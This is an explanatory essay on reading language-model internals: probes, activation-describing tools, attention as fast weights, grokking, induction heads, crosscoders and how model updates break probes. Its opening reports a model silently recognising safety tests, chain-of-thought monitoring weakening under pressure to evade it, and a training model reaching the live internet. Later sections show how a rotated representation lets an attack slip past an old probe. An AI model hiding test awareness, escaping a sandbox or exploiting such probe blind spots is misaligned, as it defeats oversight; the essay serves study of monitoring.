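A long series of steps is harder to hide, because each token gets only 80 layers of computation and the last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a written token. Looped designs weaken this constraint by running the same layers several times per token. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts fear such designs could eventually lead to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all.

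The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case in which a model's activations did not match its text. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about being tested. Anthropic then used a tool that translates activations into English, and the translation included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test. In most evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned being tested.

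The tool consists of one model that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild, but the description can still contain false statements. Open-ended description also takes a lot of computation. If the describing model were as large as the example model and wrote 100 tokens about each activation list, describing one layer at one token would take 100 forward passes. Anthropic used the tool in audits before release, when speed matters less.

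In mid-2025, OpenAI researchers and others called a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that this reasoning was a less reliable guide to GPT-6 Astra than to its predecessor, mainly in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring.

### The comparison with brain-computer interfaces

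Brain-computer interfaces also read a few chosen variables in real time. Researchers record a patient's brain while the patient attempts known words or movements, train a decoder on these labelled recordings, and then use it to turn new activity into speech or cursor movements. Kaszás and colleagues report that such devices have helped patients talk, walk and use computers, but usually with a limited range of words, movements or gestures. Two speech implants in their comparison recorded about 80 and 113 neurons.

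Kaszás and colleagues expect that decoding fine movements and nuanced speech will require recordings from several orders of magnitude more neurons. A language model's developers, by contrast, can read any activation, and they could run thousands of probes if they had the labels to train them. Brain decoders and probes both lose accuracy over time, because scar tissue weakens an implant's signals and an update to a model can change the activations that a probe relies on.

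Brain interfaces and activation probes both produce readings long before anyone can explain them. An interface has to decode a word while the patient is trying to say it, though nobody can yet explain how the recorded neurons produce the word. A probe's score is ready almost as soon as the activations are, but finding out what happened takes longer. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September 2026 incident in which a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The reviewer could then establish what the model had done, but explaining which computations led to it would require much slower circuit-tracing methods.

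Mistakes are also easier to notice in a brain-computer interface, because the patient can see when the wrong word appears on the screen. An attacker who gets past a probe on a language model has good reason not to report it.

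## Artificial connections that change: attention patterns and training

A probe keeps working on a deployed model because the model's weights normally stay the same between conversations. But attention sets up new connections with every token, and training changes the stored weights.

### Attention as temporary connections

An attention head turns each token's activations into three shorter lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. In the example model, each of these has 8,192 / 64 = 128 numbers. To decide how much token i should take from token j, the head multiplies i's query by j's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then converts the totals into shares. Leaving out a scaling constant,

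weight from j to i = e^(qᵢ · kⱼ) / (sum of e^(qᵢ · kₘ) over every token m up to i)

The head's output for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 10 and 20, the output is 11. The attention weights therefore work like the weights of an ordinary unit, except that the head calculates them from the text.

The idea of connections that change with the input is older than language models. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a "slow" network that learned to set the *fast weights* of a second network while both were running. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how attention relates to this design. Without the exponential and the division, the output for token i is

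yᵢ = v₁(k₁ · qᵢ) + v₂(k₂ · qᵢ) + … + vᵢ(kᵢ · qᵢ) = Wᵢqᵢ

where W is a table of weights that grows by one product per token:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ

For example, after two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 3 and 5, W is (3, 5). The query (1, 0) then retrieves 3, and (0, 1) retrieves 5.

This equivalence is exact only for *linear attention*, a family of designs that replace the exponential with something simpler. Ordinary attention keeps every key and value and compares each new query with all the keys, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention stores everything in W, whose size is fixed. If a third token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10, W becomes (9, 13), and the query (1, 0) now retrieves 9 instead of 3. With keys of 128 numbers, a head can store at most 128 pairs without such interference.

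Schlag and colleagues reduced the problem by checking what W already returns for a key, v̄, and storing only a correction:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + β(vᵢ − v̄ᵢ)kᵢᵀ

The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. If a 7 should replace the 3 in the original table, plain addition would give 10, but this rule with β = 1 gives 7.

### 26 trillion attention weights

With full attention, every token has a weight for itself and for each token before it, in every head of every layer. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the example model computes

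80 × 64 × (100,000 × 100,001 / 2) ≈ 26 trillion

attention weights. The next token adds about 512 million more, nearly as many as the estimated 565 million synapses in the MICrONS block. The total is 64 to 100 times the number of synapses in a mouse's brain, depending on which estimate is right, and about a sixth of the 164 trillion in the human neocortex. Storing it at two bytes per weight would take 51 terabytes.

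These comparisons overstate how rich attention is. All 26 trillion weights are computed from the queries and keys, at most 131 billion numbers, which are themselves computed from the text and the model's 70 billion parameters. Nobody can calculate synapse strengths this way from a much smaller set of numbers. Within a head, the weights for each token also add up to 1, so at 100,000 tokens the average weight is 0.00001, and most must be tiny.

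An attention weight also connects two positions in a text, not two units. It multiplies all 128 numbers in a value vector by the same amount and can never be negative, whereas a synapse can inhibit. The model does not adjust the weight after computing it. If anything in the brain resembles an attention weight, it is short-term plasticity rather than the lasting strength of a synapse.

The count also depends on the architecture. If every layer could attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, the total would fall to about 2 trillion, and each new token would add 21 million. Linear attention does not compute a separate weight for each pair of tokens. Instead, it keeps a table for each head. At 128 by 128 numbers per table, the example model would store 84 million numbers, however long the text. *Higher-order Linear Attention* (2025) cites several designs that avoid full attention, including Linformer,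 the Retentive Network and gated linear attention. Because models of the same size can make very different numbers of temporary connections, the count is a poor measure of their ability.

### Saving the weights during training

Saving all 140 gigabytes of the example model's weights after each of a million training steps would take 140 petabytes, 70 times as much as the MICrONS images. Researchers instead save them occasionally, as *checkpoints*. They can recover the steps in between by restarting from a checkpoint with the same data in the same order, if they also saved the training program's internal state and the hardware repeats the arithmetic exactly. But most studies use a few dozen checkpoints, which don't show what happened between them.

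Saved checkpoints can miss an entire change that happens during training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the OLMo models have public checkpoints every 1,000 steps. The first comes after 4 billion tokens of training, which is probably too late to show induction heads forming. They found early enough public checkpoints only for the Pythia family, so they also trained their own models and saved 30 checkpoints of each, mostly near the start of training.

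### A network that learned modular addition

The most complete account of a network's training is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but nearly every test pair wrong. About 10,000 passes through the training data later, it suddenly began to get the test pairs right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

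Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights and activations. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, then combines them with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

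Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else made it slightly better. This is strong evidence that the network uses the algorithm, because if it also relied on some other computation, removing everything else would have hurt its performance.

The team then went back through training and took two measurements. First, they kept only the five frequencies in the output and measured how well these worked alone. Then they removed the five frequencies and measured how well the network still did on its training examples, which shows how much it relied on memorised answers.

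| Passes through the training data | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training examples and did not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular algorithm gradually formed, while performance on new pairs stayed poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and performance on new pairs jumped |

The training procedure uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. This favours the algorithm because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the jump in test results came so late because the memorised answers outweighed the algorithm's until memorisation faded. Someone watching only the test results would have concluded that the network learned the algorithm thousands of passes later than it did.

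Nanda and colleagues explained the jump after it had happened, using measurements that depend on five frequencies read from the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come. Their explanation also applies to some other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same use of trigonometry, and the same delayed jump, in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, so knowing the task is not enough to predict the algorithm.

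### The sudden formation of induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Marta Quill" and the latest token is "Marta", the head attends to the token that followed "Marta" last time and makes "Quill" more likely. The usual circuit needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer labels each token with the one before it, and the induction head then attends to the token labelled "Marta". This is one of the few attention patterns for which researchers know what information moves and why.

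*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that these heads form abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is about 1 to 2% of training for large models. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their overall error briefly fell faster than before or after.

The timing alone does not show that induction heads caused the improvement, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* emphasises. The original team therefore changed the architecture so that each token's key could include information about the preceding token, which the earlier head normally provides. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner. This is much better evidence than the timing, though it comes from altered models.

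*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) investigated why the change is sudden. The study held chosen activations fixed throughout training on artificial data, an approach modelled on switching neurons with light. It identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce an induction head, so progress in one may bring little visible benefit until the others have formed.

Researchers first noticed the sudden formation of induction heads after the fact, but they can now estimate its timing in advance. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different settings and gave each one a random sequence twice, to see how strongly any head attended to the token after the earlier occurrence. They found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear is roughly

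N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, N is about 46 million. The size of the model made no significant difference in the range they studied, up to 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, but the team seems to have calculated this on the runs it used to fit the formula, which is an easier test than forecasting new ones.

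If the formula holds for the example model, with 512 passages of 8,192 tokens in each batch, induction heads should appear after about 900 million tokens, or around step 210 of a million. The formula doesn't predict whether the heads will form at all. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer never formed any, and those trained on text with fewer repeated word pairs formed weaker ones. Researchers had to find an induction head in a finished model before they could write such a formula.

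### Following features across checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints learn different dictionaries, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature in one is the same as a feature in the other. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints together. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations that three checkpoints produce for the same token, the crosscoder computes

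z = f(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁, and likewise for x̂₂ and x̂₃

Each feature has one activity in z but a separate direction in D₁, D₂ and D₃. If its direction has almost no length at the first checkpoint but a considerable length at the second, the feature probably formed between them.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study how three models, each with about a billion parameters, learned to match verbs to their subjects. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. The team estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

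| Feature in Pythia | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Singular "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features tend to respond to particular words or fragments, and the later ones to grammatical categories. The model kept changing how it did the task long after its accuracy had levelled off. OLMo's accuracy also mostly stopped rising after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. An explanation of the model at 4 billion tokens would have been out of date by the end of training, even though the test results had not changed.

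*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applied crosscoders to a series of checkpoints and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, and that more complex ones appear later. Before that point, the model mainly learns statistical regularities in the text. Both projects explained the changes after they had happened, and Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for past jumps in accuracy and activations.

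It can also be unclear when a model learned something. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a table called the *readout*, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. In simplified form,

score for a word = h × w

where h is what the activations contain and w is the readout's weight for that word. If h is 2 whenever the subject is plural but w is still 0, the model shows no preference for a plural verb. When w grows to 3, the score jumps to 6, although nothing about h has changed.

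*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in real models. At step 512, a probe on the activations of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was no better than chance. The team also fitted a single dictionary to the readout tables of 32 checkpoints and found that the Pythia readouts reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Induction heads form in large models at around the same point, so tests based on a model's output could confuse the two events.

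He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout developed earlier and closed the gap between probe and output sooner, with little effect on the final error. The researchers controlled the timing of the change rather than just describing it, but only in models with 31 million parameters and with one run per setting.

### Whether deployed models learn from use

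Most widely used language models do not learn from their users in any lasting way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that a frontier model's weights are frozen once it is deployed. Praising a chatbot's answer does not change them. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the same limitation and lists three ways to address it: giving a system a memory, letting it revise its own instructions, or updating its weights. The first two change the text a model receives, and therefore its activations and attention, but not its weights.

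Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, is the clearest exception. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. When Cursor described the method, releasing a version and collecting data from it took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28% more often. Cursor also retrains Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, on interactions with users, and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours.

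This is very fast retraining, but the weights still do not change during a conversation. Users provide the data, a separate training process updates the weights, and Cursor then replaces the old version. A server can answer many people with the same copy of the weights, which would be much harder if each person's use changed them differently. Personal updates would probably have to be small additions to a shared model.

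Researchers are working on systems that learn more continuously. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a system in which agents improve during deployment from a stream of tasks they can attempt only once each. *Learning, Fast and Slow* puts task-specific lessons into the model's input text, which it calls "fast" weights, and changes the parameters more slowly. The outputs of models trained this way stayed closer to the original model's than the outputs of models trained only by changing their parameters.

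Frequent updates also complicate safety testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the model in use after six months would have different weights from the one evaluators tested.

### What new weights do to old features and probes

An update to a model can make a probe fail without removing the information the probe reads. Suppose an attack produces activations of (5, 0), the probe's weights are (1, 0) and its alarm threshold is 3. The probe scores the attack 5 and raises the alarm. If an update rotates the model's representation of attacks by 60 degrees, the same attack produces (2.5, 4.3). The old probe now scores it 2.5 and does not raise the alarm, although a probe with weights of (0.5, 0.87) would still score it 5.

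How often this happens depends on the update. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work after a model's representations rotate. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that further training of a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics mainly altered a small subset of its features, and it tries to predict which ones before training begins. In contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found large changes in a model that matches images with text. After ordinary retraining, the similarity between its old and new representations was only 0.40, where 1 means no change in their geometry, and the old features no longer described the model well.

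The risk is greater if developers train a model to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that an unchanged probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. It compares keeping the old probe, updating it after each change to the model, and training a new one from scratch.

It is also not enough to check that an earlier edit is still present in the weights, because the behaviour it produced can weaken anyway. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights researchers had edited to produce a certain behaviour. Further training often weakened the behaviour but never reversed more than 2% of the edit. It changed the weights almost three times as strongly along the edited direction as along random directions, but about 93% of that change did nothing to undo the edit.

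Developers can detect such changes much more easily than neuroscientists who study representational drift, because they can keep the old version and run both on identical inputs. Even with a new version every five hours, a year of the example model's weights would take up only about 245 terabytes. Updating a probe takes little compute. Running 10,000 labelled prompts of 1,000 tokens each through the example model would take eight chips about seven minutes, and fitting the probe would add little to that.

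New feature dictionaries take longer to make. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 400 million tokens, and just running the example model on that much text would take the same eight chips nearly five hours. On Cursor's schedule, another version of the model would be out by then. More chips would shorten the wait, but a researcher needed about a day to interpret each circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. At that pace, the model would change four or five times before the researcher had explained one circuit.
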